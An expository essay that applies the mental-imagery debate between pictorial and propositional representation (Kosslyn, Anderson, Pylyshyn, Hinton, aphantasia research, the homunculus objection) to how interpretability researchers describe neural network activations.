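# Pictorial and propositional readings of what neural networks represent internally

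## What does it mean to call an internal state a picture or a proposition?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task, such as labelling photographs or continuing a text, from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It produces long lists of numbers between receiving an input and giving an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the causal mechanisms inside it, often treat those numbers as representations of things in the world. They describe these representations in two ways. On the pictorial reading, a pattern of numbers depicts an object, roughly as a drawing does, while on the propositional reading it encodes that something is the case, roughly as a statement does. Psychologists and philosophers argued over the same two options from the 1970s on, in a debate about what underlies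 the images people form in their minds. The most careful definitions come from that debate.

### From an input to an activation

A network that labels photographs takes as input a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, for example one that turns every negative sum into zero. The list of all the units' outputs is that layer's activation. Each later layer does the same to the list from the layer before it, and the last layer's numbers score the possible labels. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every photograph.

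Language models take in text, which software first cuts into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). Most of these models are transformers, a network design in which each token becomes a list of numbers, its embedding, and every later layer adds something to that list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes this design, calls the running total the residual stream. A layer "reads" from the stream by a multiplication that extracts some of what is there, and "writes" by adding its result back in. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so the twentieth layer can use what the third added.

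Each token position has its own stream, and components called attention heads carry information between positions. In a model that generates text, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. Suppose the input is "the cup is to the left of the plate". At "plate", an attention head can copy in something that an earlier layer wrote at "cup". After enough layers, the activation at "plate" may carry information about the whole arrangement, so it would be misleading to call it the activation "for plate".

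Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of the residual stream's lists of numbers, together with all the matrices that interact with them, without changing the model's behavior. A number's position in the list therefore has no significance of its own, and writing the list out in rows and looking for an outline would not reveal a picture. They add that such a purely linear stream is very unusual among network designs, so the point does not automatically carry over to networks that process images.

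### Vehicle, content and format

Coloured paper, binary code in a memory drive and patterns of activity in a brain can all represent the face of the politician Ursula von der Leyen, to use an example from *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, 2023). The face is the content, which is what the representation is about. The paper, code or brain activity is the vehicle, the physical or computational state that does the representing. Strictly, the vehicle includes only the properties that the system using it is sensitive to. On a map, for example, the printed shapes and colours count, but the type of paper does not. Format is the way the structure of the vehicle carries the content. A photograph of von der Leyen and a verbal description of her face are in different formats, and the difference matters in practice because the photograph is more useful for finding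 her in a crowd.

The phrase "a cat neuron" can blur the distinctions between vehicle, content and format. It can refer to the vehicle, a unit in a network whose output rises and falls, or to the content, the cats that the unit responds to. It can also suggest that the network contains a picture of a cat, which would be a claim about format. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, found that well-known interpretability papers confuse vehicle and content when they use the word "feature". In their 2020 paper on circuits, Chris Olah and colleagues used the word for parts of the network that weights connect, and elsewhere for things that neurons recognise, such as a dog's head. They also described a unit that responds to the eyes and whiskers of cats, to furry legs and to the fronts of cars. Calling that unit a cat neuron would identify the vehicle correctly but misdescribe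 its content.

The phrase doesn't settle whether the format is pictorial or propositional. The output of one unit is a single number, so it has no parts that could correspond to ears or whiskers, or serve as subject and predicate.

### A cup and a plate

Suppose a system has to store the fact that a cup stands to the left of a plate. It could use a small grid, with a 1 wherever there is something and a 0 wherever there is nothing:

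```
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
1 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 1
```

A system could represent a cup to the left of a plate with a picture, in which a shape on the left is the cup seen from the side and a line on the right is the plate. Or it could use a formula, LEFT-OF(cup, plate).

The usual test for a pictorial format comes from Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979). The lead author, the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, was the main experimental defender of pictorial mental images. If a representation depicts an object, every part of the representation represents the corresponding part of the object. For example, the rear of an imagined car represents the rear of the car. The words "my car" fail this test because "my" is part of the phrase but doesn't stand for any part of the car, an example Kosslyn and colleagues credit to the philosopher Ned Block. The grid passes the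 test. Its far-left column of three 1s, for instance, represents the left wall of the cup. The formula fails because "LEFT-OF" doesn't stand for any part of the scene, although "cup" and "plate" do.

Kosslyn and colleagues concluded from the test that a depiction cannot give an object's shape without also giving it a size and an orientation. The cup in the grid is three cells wide and upright, even if only its shape matters. Kirby and Kosslyn (1990) make the same point about relations in *Thinking Visually*. Placing one unit two inches northwest of another also puts it to the left of and above the other, at a specific distance and in a specific direction. So the grid stores that the plate is wider than the cup and that two empty columns separate them, though nobody entered either fact.

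A representation can be pictorial even if its numbers are not physically laid out as a grid in the hardware. Forty numbers stored in a single row still form a grid if the processes that use them treat the eleventh as the cell below the first. Kosslyn and colleagues described the medium of mental images as spatial only in relation to the processes that interpret the image, and they called mental images "quasi-pictorial" partly because one cannot hang them on a wall. So the fact that an activation is "just a list of numbers" is not evidence for or against its being pictorial.

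For the propositional format the classic statement is by Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*. A proposition has three marks:

- It is abstract: a sentence can express it, but it does not depend on the features of that particular sentence.
- It has a truth value, so that it makes sense to ask whether it is true or false.
- It has rules of formation, which determine what counts as well formed. LEFT-OF(cup, plate) does, and cup(LEFT-OF, plate) does not.

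Propositions are abstract, so "propositional" does not mean "verbal". "The cup is to the left of the plate" and its German translation are different strings of words, but a propositional system would normally store both as one formula. Anderson notes that theorists dispute how far this should go, and that the classical definition does not require paraphrases to have the same representation. A system can also store words without storing propositions. Anderson describes a model of memory with two codes, one of pictures and one of word strings, and insists that the word strings are mere sequences, something like recorded sounds, and not propositions. Conversely, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* counts a computer's strings of 0s and 1s as "descriptional" representations, although they are not in a natural language.

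That entry, however, defines "descriptional" mainly by exclusion: whatever is not pictorial qualifies. Anderson's stricter definition excludes simple lists, unstructured associations and procedures as well as arrays and pictures, though he suggests that a list might qualify as a proposition if it has identifiable predicate and argument parts. He concedes that his marks are not operational definitions and that borderline cases will need judgment. The choice of definition matters a great deal for neural networks. An activation that fails Kosslyn's test is descriptional under the encyclopedia's definition, but under Anderson's it may well be neither a picture nor a proposition. Anderson's definition seems more useful, because the encyclopedia's would make the propositional view correct whenever nobody finds a picture.

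In the table example, the formula has to specify a relation, the things related and their order. It can leave open how far apart the cup and plate are, how big each is and whether the cup is upside down. We can add these details, as in DISTANCE(cup, plate, 20 cm), but only one at a time. We can also put "not" in front of the formula to express only that the cup is *not* to the left of the plate. No arrangement of filled cells can depict only that, because it would have to show the cup somewhere else.

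The grid must specify sizes, distances and orientations, but it can leave open colour, material and whether there is coffee in the cup. Some philosophers have denied that pictures can leave such things open. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their critics call this the photographic fallacy and point out that a stick figure of a woman need not show whether she is wearing a watch. A tiger's stripes are a harder case. A drawing can omit them, but if it includes them, it seems to show a definite number unless it is blurred.

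The grid is also ambiguous. It fits "the plate is wider than the cup" as well as "the cup is to the left", and the shape read as a cup could be a bucket. Kosslyn and colleagues grant that images in general have this problem. An image of John sitting could represent John, John's head, or bent knees, and if the directions for reading it were another image, that image would be ambiguous too. They conclude that images can be one form of representation in memory but not the only one.

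The formats also differ in how they are updated. If a fork, a spoon and a glass are on the table with the cup, and the cup is moved to the far right, a system that uses a grid only has to shift seven filled cells to update every relation between the cup and the other objects. A system that uses a list of formulas has to rewrite each relation separately. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani describe the same contrast for female baboons, which keep track of who outranks whom in a large troop. If they stored the ranks as separate statements, they would have to revise many of them whenever one animal rose.

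They are nonetheless wary of definitions that start from familiar pictures and sentences. A public picture depends on conventions, intentions and people able to interpret it. The formats inside a brain or a network are part of the explanation of how a system comes to have such abilities, so borrowing the public categories would be circular. They propose to sort formats by what computations can do to the vehicles, the internal states that carry content. For the table, the test is whether the system's operations can shift blocks of cells or whether they can swap the two arguments of a relation. Whether a person would find the vehicle picture-like no longer matters. Other theorists define formats by the kind of content they carry or by the mapping from vehicle to content, and the dispute is unresolved. Kosslyn's and Anderson's definitions at least make it fairly clear when a given state fails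 them.

### Propositions as contents, and attitudes towards them

A single unit could be on when the cup is to the left of the plate and off otherwise. It would represent a whole fact, and it could be wrong. But it would have no part for the cup, no part for the plate and no rules of formation, so its format would not be propositional by Anderson's criteria. Finding that a network tracks a fact therefore doesn't show that it builds its representation of that fact out of representations of objects and properties. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists whether and how models do this as an open question.

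They also distinguish a proposition from an attitude towards it, as the philosopher David Chalmers has urged interpretability researchers to do. Believing that the house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire. A robot that lays tables could hold LEFT-OF(cup, plate) as a belief or as a goal. If a guest moves the cup to the right of the plate, a robot with the belief should give it up, while a robot with the goal should move the cup back. The formula is the same in both cases, so inspecting it would not reveal which attitude the robot has.

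### Carrying information, representing, and having a format

Three claims about an activation are easy to confuse. The weakest is that it carries information about where the cup is. This means only that the two are statistically dependent, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the standard measure:

I(X, Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The measure is symmetric, so the cup carries exactly as much information about the activation as the activation carries about the cup, but nobody would say that the cup represents the activation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that, by this definition, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Computer scientists often use "representation" this loosely, and for many of their purposes it does no harm.

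A stronger claim is that the activation represents where the cup is. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three criteria for representation from Harding (2023): information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. The use must exploit the information. In an example from *Representation in large language models*, a map of Toronto can be used to navigate or to mop up milk, but only navigating exploits the map's information about the streets. Information can also be present without being used. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it.

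The possibility of error matters because without it, content is too easy to attribute. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. Baker and colleagues note that if correlation is all that counts, the brain state involved correctly represents "face or outlet" and no mistake has occurred. They do not think every research project needs a notion of representation that allows for error, and they treat information, potential use and actual use as suited to different projects. But a state that nothing downstream uses does little to explain what a network does.

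The strongest claim is that the activation represents the cup's position in a particular format. Much of what Baker and colleagues say about a "usable format", however, concerns how easily a later stage can extract the information, often by a simple weighted sum. The retina's output contains enough information to identify an object, but not in a form that a weighted sum could extract. This is a question about accessibility, and it applies to both grids and formulas. Showing that a system uses a state also doesn't show what format the state has. Studies of how frogs catch prey identified the neural states that support the behaviour, but researchers still debate the format of those states. Similarly, an experimenter might alter an activation and find that the model's answer about the cup changes from "left" to "right". That result alone would be consistent with either a shift of seven cells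 in a grid or a swap of two arguments in a formula.

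## What did the mental-imagery debate settle?

Both sides in the mental-imagery debate agreed that people experience "seeing" things that are not in front of them, but they disagreed about what produces the experience. In a comparison from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a box has a crude image of a rabbit on its surface. The image could come from a slide projector inside the box or from a computer that turns pixels black or grey according to strings of 0s and 1s, and you can't tell which by looking at it. The word "image" added to the confusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, writers use it for the experience, for a picture-like representation behind the experience, and for any representation behind it, often without saying which they mean.

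Psychologists therefore needed evidence that did not depend on how images seem to the people who have them. From the 1970s on they timed people's answers, and from the 1990s on they also scanned their brains. The results leave little doubt that imagining something uses some of the same processes as seeing it, but whether those processes work on a picture is much less certain.

### Rotation times and the display model

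In 1971 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of geometric figures in different orientations and timed how long they took to judge whether the two were the same. According to *On Picturing a Candle*, a history of imagery research, the time increased linearly with the angle between the figures. Shepard and Metzler took this to mean that people mentally rotated one figure until they could compare it with the other.

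The result is odd if people store shapes as descriptions, because a system could then compare the statements about how the parts fit together and ignore the angle. A picture always shows a shape at a particular orientation, so a system that matches pictures has to line them up first. Kosslyn and colleagues used this argument in 1979 to defend their unusually detailed computer model of imagery.

They started from the idea that a mental image is like the display on a computer screen, which a program draws from data that are not a picture. In the model, long-term memory holds two kinds of file about an object. One lists the points that make up the object's appearance, each by its distance and angle from a centre. The other lists facts in propositional format, for instance that a chair has a cushion and that the cushion lies flush on the seat. To form an image, a procedure called PICTURE turns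 the list of points into filled cells in a grid, the "visual buffer". To add a cushion, FIND searches the grid for the pattern of points that forms a seat, PUT works out the cushion's position and size, and PICTURE draws it there. Other procedures enlarge, shrink, rotate or shift the grid's contents in small steps. The buffer has limited area and resolution. Its contents are faintest near the edges and disappear unless the system keeps refreshing them.

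The leading pictorial theory combined the two views, with descriptions in long-term memory and pictures only in a temporary display. Its defenders had to show that the display plays a causal role in thinking, unlike the lights that flash on the outside of a computer while it adds, which have no effect on the result.

### Scanning, small images and overflow

If mental images are spread out in space, it should take longer to move attention between points that are further apart. To test this, Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser taught people to draw a map of an imaginary island. It had seven objects on it, such as a hut and a tree, placed so that the 21 distances between pairs all differed by at least half a centimetre. The participants then imagined the map and focused on one object. When they heard the name of a second object, they looked for it on the image and pressed a button when they reached it.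 They took longer when the two objects were further apart.

Another group also imagined the map and focused on an object, but they only had to say whether the next name belonged to something on the map, and they did not have to consult the image. Distance made no difference to their response times. This counts against the view that everyone was searching a list of facts about the island, with the image as a by-product, because both groups should then have slowed down with distance.

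In an earlier scanning experiment, longer distances also had more objects along the way, so people might have been passing from link to link in a network of stored facts rather than scanning an image. The researchers then varied distance separately from the number of letters in between, and found that each independently added time. In another experiment, people saw a schematic face and learned how large to imagine it only after it was gone. Scanning from the mouth to the eyes took longer on a larger face. The way they first stored the face can't explain this, because they stored it before they knew the size.

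People also took longer to find the parts of an animal when they imagined the animal small. In another comparison, people were quicker to confirm that a cat has claws than that it has a head when they had no instructions to use imagery, but quicker with the head when they had to find the part on an image. People associate claws with cats more strongly than heads. The result with images therefore counts against an objection a critic could raise, that a request for a small image makes people call up fewer facts about the animal, because the most strongly associated facts should then come first.

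The "overflow" experiments were designed to measure the edge of the display. Participants imagined an object far away, then imagined walking towards it until it seemed too big to fit in view, and estimated how far away it was at that point. An object of length *s* at distance *d* takes up an angle of 2 arctan(*s*/2*d*) in the field of view. If the display has a fixed edge, this angle should be the same whenever an object overflows, so an object twice as long should overflow at twice the distance. The angle stayed roughly constant for pictures that people had just seen, but when people only heard animals named, it was sometimes smaller for larger animals. The researchers got similar angles by timing how long people took to scan the longest line that would fit in an image.

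### Pylyshyn's objection: tacit knowledge

Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist and the most persistent critic of the pictorial theory, did not dispute the reaction times but denied that they had anything to do with a display. His book *Seeing and Visualizing* gives the example of imagining a ball dropped from ten feet and then from five. The imagined fall from ten feet takes longer because you know that longer falls take longer, not because there is gravity inside the image. If so, mistaken beliefs should produce mistaken images. Ian Howard of York University dropped metal rings behind a screen and asked people to catch them by poking a rod through a hole. Their timing showed that they expected the rings to fall at a constant speed, and heavier rings to fall faster. Pylyshyn expects imagined balls to break the laws of physics in a similar way.

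Pylyshyn argued that people rely here on tacit knowledge, which they can use without necessarily being able to state it. They know that small things are hard to make out and that it takes time to look from one end of a map to the other. When an experimenter asks them to imagine looking, they reproduce what looking would be like, including how long it would take. They need not be cheating or trying to please anyone. In a commentary on Kosslyn and colleagues, Pylyshyn pointed out that participants could interpret the instructions in the scanning experiments in two ways. They could use the image to answer a question, or they could imagine watching something happen. Anyone who imagines watching has to make longer distances take longer, because otherwise they would be imagining the event wrongly.

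Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, illustrates the point with a sealed box that transmits English words in Morse code. Two short pulses (i) usually come before a single short one (e), except after the sequence for c, because the words follow the spelling rule "i before e except after c". An engineer could study the box's wiring for years without finding this explanation.

Pylyshyn proposed a test for whether an effect comes from a fixed mental mechanism or from what a person knows. If the effect changes with the person's beliefs, goals or understanding of the task, it is cognitively penetrable and does not reveal a fixed property of the mechanism. The time people take to scan a mental image looks penetrable. Pylyshyn reported that, in several studies in his laboratory, people could imagine a map on which a light goes off in one place just as another comes on elsewhere, and switch attention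 between the two without any delay that depended on distance. Richman, Mitchell and Reznick gave people a map with two equally long roads, one with a sign reading 80 miles and the other 20, and people took longer to scan the road marked 80.

Kosslyn and his co-authors replied that people can alter their times when prompted, but that this doesn't show they did so in the island experiment. When the researchers left out participants who had mentioned both distance and response time, or who admitted to sometimes manipulating their times, the link between time and distance grew stronger more often than it grew weaker. They also ran an experiment without any instruction to scan. People imagined an object, focused on one end of it, and then decided as quickly as possible, by any method they liked, whether it had some property. They answered faster when the property was at the end they were focusing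 on, but only for judgments that other participants had previously reported needing imagery to make. The property's position made no difference to the other judgments, which were mixed into the same random sequence.

They also specified which parts of the model a person's knowledge can affect. People can decide what to put in the buffer and how fast to rotate it, and they can move an image gradually or erase it and redraw it in the new position (a "blink" transformation). They cannot change the buffer itself, for example by making it four-dimensional. Pylyshyn thought they had conceded his point. If an overseeing process can choose whether to scan or to blink, and at what speed, he argued, then that process explains the reaction times and the display does not. Crossing real space takes time, but a program can go from any cell of a grid to any other in one step, so a merely "functional" space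 explains nothing until someone says why the system must pass through the cells in between. And people may fail to imagine a four-dimensional block simply because they do not know what one would look like.

Pylyshyn's objection is strongest against the scanning experiments whose instructions all but asked people to imitate looking. It is weaker against the experiment in which people could answer as they liked, although someone who chooses to imagine looking at the object may still draw on what they know about looking. However, the tacit-knowledge explanation can be made to fit almost any result after the fact, and it leaves open what format people use to represent the imagined event while they simulate it.

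### Hinton's alternative to the grid

Geoffrey Hinton, later one of the founders of deep learning, proposed a mechanism that could replace the grid. His commentary, "Imagery without arrays", appeared alongside the paper by Kosslyn and colleagues. Hinton's structural descriptions have nodes for objects and their parts, and labelled links for the three-dimensional spatial relations between them. Each object has its own frame of reference, with its own top and front, so the position of a cup's handle relative to the cup stays the same when the cup turns. Hinton calls such relations intrinsic. While a person imagines the cup, the system also attaches to each node a projective relation, which gives its position and orientation relative to the viewer. To work out something it has not stored, such as whether the handle points at a plate, the system picks a viewpoint, calculates where each part lies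 from there, and compares the results, without filling in any cells of a grid.

This scheme represents positions and angles as continuous quantities, so the system can rotate an object by gradually changing the numbers for its orientation. Hinton admitted that it was unclear why gradual changes should be easier than a sudden one.

The explanation of zooming is neater. Suppose the system stores each position with an error of up to one unit. If a person imagines a large cat with its ears at positions 40 and 60, the gap of 20 may be wrong by up to 2. If they imagine a small cat with its ears at 4 and 6, the error may be as large as the gap itself. They have to enlarge the cat before they can judge the gap, and the stored intrinsic relations let them keep its parts in proportion. Small images are therefore hard to inspect on this account too, even though it has no cells in which details could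 blur together.

Anyone can try Hinton's demonstration against the grid. Imagine the outlines of two equilateral triangles of the same size, one upright and the other upside down, with its tip resting on the middle of the upright triangle's base. How many parallelograms are there? People often find the diamond in the middle, but they have much more trouble with the other two than they would with a drawing:

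```
____________
\    /\    /
 \  /  \  /
  \/    \/
  /\    /\
 /  \  /  \
/____\/____\
```

One parallelogram leans to the right, from the left half of the bottom edge to the right half of the top edge, and the other is its mirror image. If a mental image were a plain grid of filled cells, people should be able to find these shapes in it as they do on paper. On Hinton's account, they struggle because they have stored two triangles and the relation between them, and that description doesn't include the parallelograms. People who instead think of the figure as two overlapping parallelograms find it easy to imagine the parallelograms sliding apart sideways, and very hard to imagine the triangles separating vertically.

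Kosslyn and his co-authors answered that the buffer fades. The parts of an image formed first are fainter than those formed last, so a shape that cuts across both triangles does not stand out. This explanation uses only assumptions already in the model, but it gives up some of the appeal of inner pictures, which was that people could find things in them that they had never put there. People can still do this in some cases, such as seeing that an N on its side makes a Z, or that a D on its back on top of a J makes an umbrella.

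Their better evidence against Hinton was that people rotate larger images more slowly. A grid would explain this, because a larger image has more cells to process at each step. In a structural description, rotation changes only the numbers for an object's orientation, so its size should not matter. They also asked why people rotate shapes before comparing them if people already store shapes in a form that does not depend on viewpoint, and Hinton's theory has no obvious answer.

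Neither theory explained everything. Another commentator, Alan Richardson, pointed out that blind people in a 1976 study by Marmor and Zaback had shown the same rise in response time with rotation angle as sighted people. The rise is therefore not evidence of a specifically visual display, although it could still be evidence of a spatial one.

### Looking for the display in the brain

Anderson argued that behaviour could not tell the two formats apart, and Pylyshyn argued that a spatial display explains the timings only if it is literally spatial. The obvious next step was to look for such a display in the brain. In *Mental Images and the Brain*, Kosslyn (2005) identifies the visual buffer with areas of the cortex that form maps of the visual field. In the early visual cortex, at the back of the head, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points in the scene, so the distances between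 parts of an activity pattern roughly reflect the distances between parts of the object. As in the 1979 model, there is no picture in long-term memory. Kosslyn thinks the temporal lobes store shapes in a compressed code, which the brain has to unpack into the map. If this is right, the early visual cortex should be active during imagery, and disturbing it should disturb imagery.

The first scanning studies were published in 1993. Kosslyn's group asked people to visualise a letter in a grid and decide whether it would cover an X, and Le Bihan's group asked people to visualise sets of stripes. Both found activity in the primary visual cortex, the largest of the map-like areas. A later study from Kosslyn's laboratory gave people the same task with their eyes open and with their eyes closed, and about 90 per cent of the locations active in either condition were active in both. This overlap shows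 that imagery and vision share mechanisms, but it is weak evidence about their format, since the brain might use descriptions for both.

The location of the activity is more informative. *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery* (Dijkstra, 2024) describes a 2004 study in which Klein and colleagues asked people to imagine horizontal or vertical bow-tie shapes. Imagining a shape activated the part of the map for the matching midline of the visual field. Other researchers trained a program to identify which letter, shape or object a person was looking at from activity in the early visual cortex. The same program could then identify what a person was only imagining more often than chance. There is also some evidence from disrupting this area. According to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, Kosslyn and others stimulated the early visual cortex and found that it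 plays a causal part in imagery.

However, a number of studies found no activity in the early visual cortex during imagery. Dijkstra thinks many of them measured the wrong thing. This part of the cortex is so sensitive to position and detail that if people imagine a tree slightly differently each time, the activity will differ too, and averaging will hide it. Imagery may also work by suppressing irrelevant neurons, in which case the pattern of activity could carry information about the image even if the overall level stayed the same or fell. And many images contain very little detail. In one study, people imagined someone walking into a room and knocking a ball off a table, and most of them had not imagined basic details such as the colour of the ball. Dijkstra concludes that imagery can involve the early visual cortex but doesn't have to.

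Some patients with damage to the early visual cortex can still form mental images, which is harder to explain away. Dijkstra suggests that their images may lack fine detail, but says this still needs testing. Others, including the neurologist Paolo Bartolomeo, argue that the left fusiform gyrus, which lies further forward, matters more for imagery than the early visual cortex.

Pearson and Kosslyn (2015) subtitled their paper *The heterogeneity of mental representation* "ending the imagery debate", but they conclude only that people do not always rely on propositional representations and can also use at least one other format, a depictive one. Pylyshyn had already rejected this kind of argument. His 2002 paper defends what he calls the null hypothesis, that thinking in images uses the same format as any other thinking and differs only in being about how things look. He admitted that in his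 "heart of hearts" he did not believe it, but he thought that nobody had yet spelled out how the formats differed. In another essay, *Is the "imagery debate" over?*, he saw little reason to think that brain imaging could show which theory was right.

The bow-tie result makes the null hypothesis harder to maintain, because the layout of the activity follows that of the imagined shape. But since Kosslyn defined the medium of images by the processes that interpret it, someone still has to show that later stages of processing in the brain use this layout. Disrupting the area can show that imagery depends on it, but not that the area's map-like layout matters.

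### People who report no images

In the nineteenth century Francis Galton found people, some of them leading scientists, who said they had no mental images. Researchers now call the lifelong condition congenital aphantasia. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people who have it perform quite typically in several tasks that were supposed to require imagery, such as mental rotation and counting the windows in one's house. This is a problem for the view that the rotation times are evidence that people inspect a picture in the mind's eye. People with aphantasia could be using images they are not aware of, or solving the tasks in some other way.

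Liu and Bartolomeo gave people pairs of words such as "beaver" and "fox" and asked which animal was longer, along with similar questions about faces and spatial layouts. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* reports that people with aphantasia were as accurate as everyone else but slower on everything except spatial layouts. Liu and Bartolomeo suggested that people with aphantasia do generate images good enough for the task but lack conscious access to them. Jacobs and colleagues found that one person with aphantasia matched the controls on a visual memory task until it demanded high precision. That person may have used a non-visual strategy for the easier levels.

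Aphantasia is more than a different way of describing the same experience. *Missing images* reports that people with aphantasia recall fewer details of their own past, including times, places and emotions as well as visual details. Their pupils also contract less when they try to imagine something bright.

In January 2025, researchers at the University of New South Wales and South China Normal University published brain scans of people with aphantasia who were trying to form images. The participants' primary visual cortex became active, and UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025) presented this as evidence of unconscious images. *Imageless imagery in aphantasia*, an earlier preprint from the same project by Meng, Chang and colleagues, explains that they measured both the strength of the activity and whether a program could decode its pattern. The dispute that followed was mainly about the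 pattern. In *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) replied that the patterns in people with aphantasia do not resemble those in perception, whereas the patterns of ordinary imagery usually do. They argued that the signals should therefore not count as imagery.

If they are right, people with aphantasia compare and rotate shapes without anything like the display Kosslyn described, so the tasks that made the display famous do not require one. People with ordinary imagery might still use it. If the signals are unconscious images, everyone could be using the display, but having one would not be enough to produce the experience of seeing. The answer may also differ from person to person. Phillips (2025) proposes in *Aphantasia reimagined* that "aphantasia" labels a range of deficits, each of which spares different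 abilities.

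## Does an inner picture need an inner observer?

Kosslyn's theory puts a display in the head. Critics of inner pictures have long objected that somebody in the head, a homunculus (Latin for "little man"), would then have to look at it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a comparison that the philosopher Daniel Dennett made in 1969. A fool mounts a television camera on his car and connects it to a small receiver under the bonnet so that the engine can see where it is going. The picture of the road makes no difference to how the engine runs.

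Set out in steps, the objection is:

1. A picture represents something only for someone who sees it and interprets it.
2. So if people think with inner pictures, something inside them has to see and interpret those pictures.
3. Seeing and interpreting are what the inner pictures were supposed to explain. If a person needs inner pictures to do these things, the inner viewer needs them too.
4. The inner viewer's pictures need another viewer, who needs more pictures, and the explanation never ends.

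One can resist the argument at step 3, by denying that the inner viewer needs all of a person's abilities, or at step 1, by denying that a representation needs a viewer at all.

### The boxer and the duck-rabbit

Step 1 mentions interpreting as well as seeing because pictures, like the grid with the cup, are ambiguous. In a commentary on Kosslyn and colleagues, the philosopher John Heil used an example that goes back to Wittgenstein. A drawing of a boxer in a certain stance can show someone how to stand, how not to stand, or how one particular man once stood, and nothing in the drawing determines which.

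Heil concluded that having a mental image is more like drawing a picture than looking at one. If you imagine a house by a pond in rural England, he thought, it makes no sense to ask whether you are certain that the house isn't made of papier-mâché or that the pond isn't in Arkansas, as it would if you were looking at a picture of them.

Some experimental evidence supports him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Quasi-Pictorial Theory of Imagery, and its Problems*, Chambers and Reisberg (1985) showed people an ambiguous figure, such as the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, for five seconds. This was too short for them to notice both readings. They then had to find the second reading in their mental image. Nobody managed it in 55 trials, even with hints. But when the same people drew the figure from their image, most soon saw the other reading in their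 drawing.

In other experiments, people did reinterpret their mental images. Kosslyn and colleagues described a pattern to some people as two overlapping rectangles and to others as four squares around a central one. People could find parts in their image that belonged to the other description, but it took them longer than finding parts that belonged to their own. So a mental image seems harder to reinterpret than a drawing, but it can still be done.

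The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defended mental pictures, proposed that each comes with a caption in an inner language. Someone who first saw a duck in the figure stores it with the caption DUCK and then has trouble reinterpreting the image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this rather ad hoc, since it is unclear why people can't remove the caption and attach another. The proposal also makes the picture's meaning depend on the caption, and philosophers have not agreed on how expressions in an inner language get their meaning.

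### Inner sentences need a reader

The homunculus problem arises for propositions as well as pictures. A formula such as LEFT-OF(cup, plate) is only a row of marks unless somebody knows that the first argument is the thing on the left. Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* recounts a farcical story Fodor himself told in 1968, about a little man in the head who consults a rulebook on how to tie shoes. He is as useless an explanation as a little man who looks at pictures.

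Defenders of propositions answer that a computer can act on strings of symbols without anyone inside it understanding them. This is a good answer, but defenders of pictures can give it too, because a computer can also act on arrays.

The complaint that nobody has ever seen a picture in the brain also applies to sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kim Sterelny's reply that sentences can come as sound waves, electrical pulses or punched cards, so they might also come as patterns of neural firing. Ned Block extends the reply to pictures. Whether a structure is a picture or a sentence depends largely on the system in which it functions, so we can't expect to recognise either by sight. The homunculus objection therefore gives no reason to prefer propositions, and both sides have to explain what uses the representation and how.

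### The mind's eye as a program

Kosslyn and colleagues wrote that the homunculus problem "is simply not a problem", and that they had expected this to be obvious because their theory ran on a computer. Programmers often say that one routine "looks at" data that another has built. This creates no regress, because the routine does one narrow job and is not a small copy of the whole program. It may use simpler routines, which may use simpler ones still. The simplest operations are carried out by hardware such as an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1.

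The grid with the cup and the plate shows how this could work. To find the cup's left wall, a routine can check each column for three stacked 1s, and two AND gates are enough to check any three cells. A second routine can find the run of five 1s in the bottom row. A third can compare the column numbers and report that the wall is to the left of the run. None of these routines has a picture of its own or a concept of a cup, so step 3 of the objection is false of them.

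Kosslyn's simulation was less complete than this suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it contained only two objects, a car and a chair, and left out the mind's eye. That seems a little harsh, because the FIND procedure did search the grid for parts such as a chair's seat. But finding one stored pattern is much simpler than examining an image of a fox and noticing that its ears are pointed. The encyclopedia suggests that if the theory still contains a homunculus, the missing mind's eye is where to expect it. David Waltz, another commentator in 1979, also wanted to know much more about the mind's eye, because an eye with all the abilities of a complete perceptual system would explain nothing.

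Researchers could not have supplied the missing part in 1979, but today's image-labelling networks do something close to its job. They use simple arithmetic to turn a grid of pixels into a label such as "fox". This shows that a grid can be useful without a person to look at it, but it isn't evidence that a brain or the middle layers of a network contain one.

### Dennett's army of idiots

Dennett turned the same idea into a general method. He replaces the clever little man with a committee of less clever ones, each with a narrower task, then replaces each member in the same way until the jobs are so simple that a machine can do them. He described this as "organizing armies of idiots to do the work". Figdor lists three conditions that the method imposes. The abilities of the parts have to be different from the ability they explain, they have to be simpler, and the division has to continue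 until no mental abilities are left.

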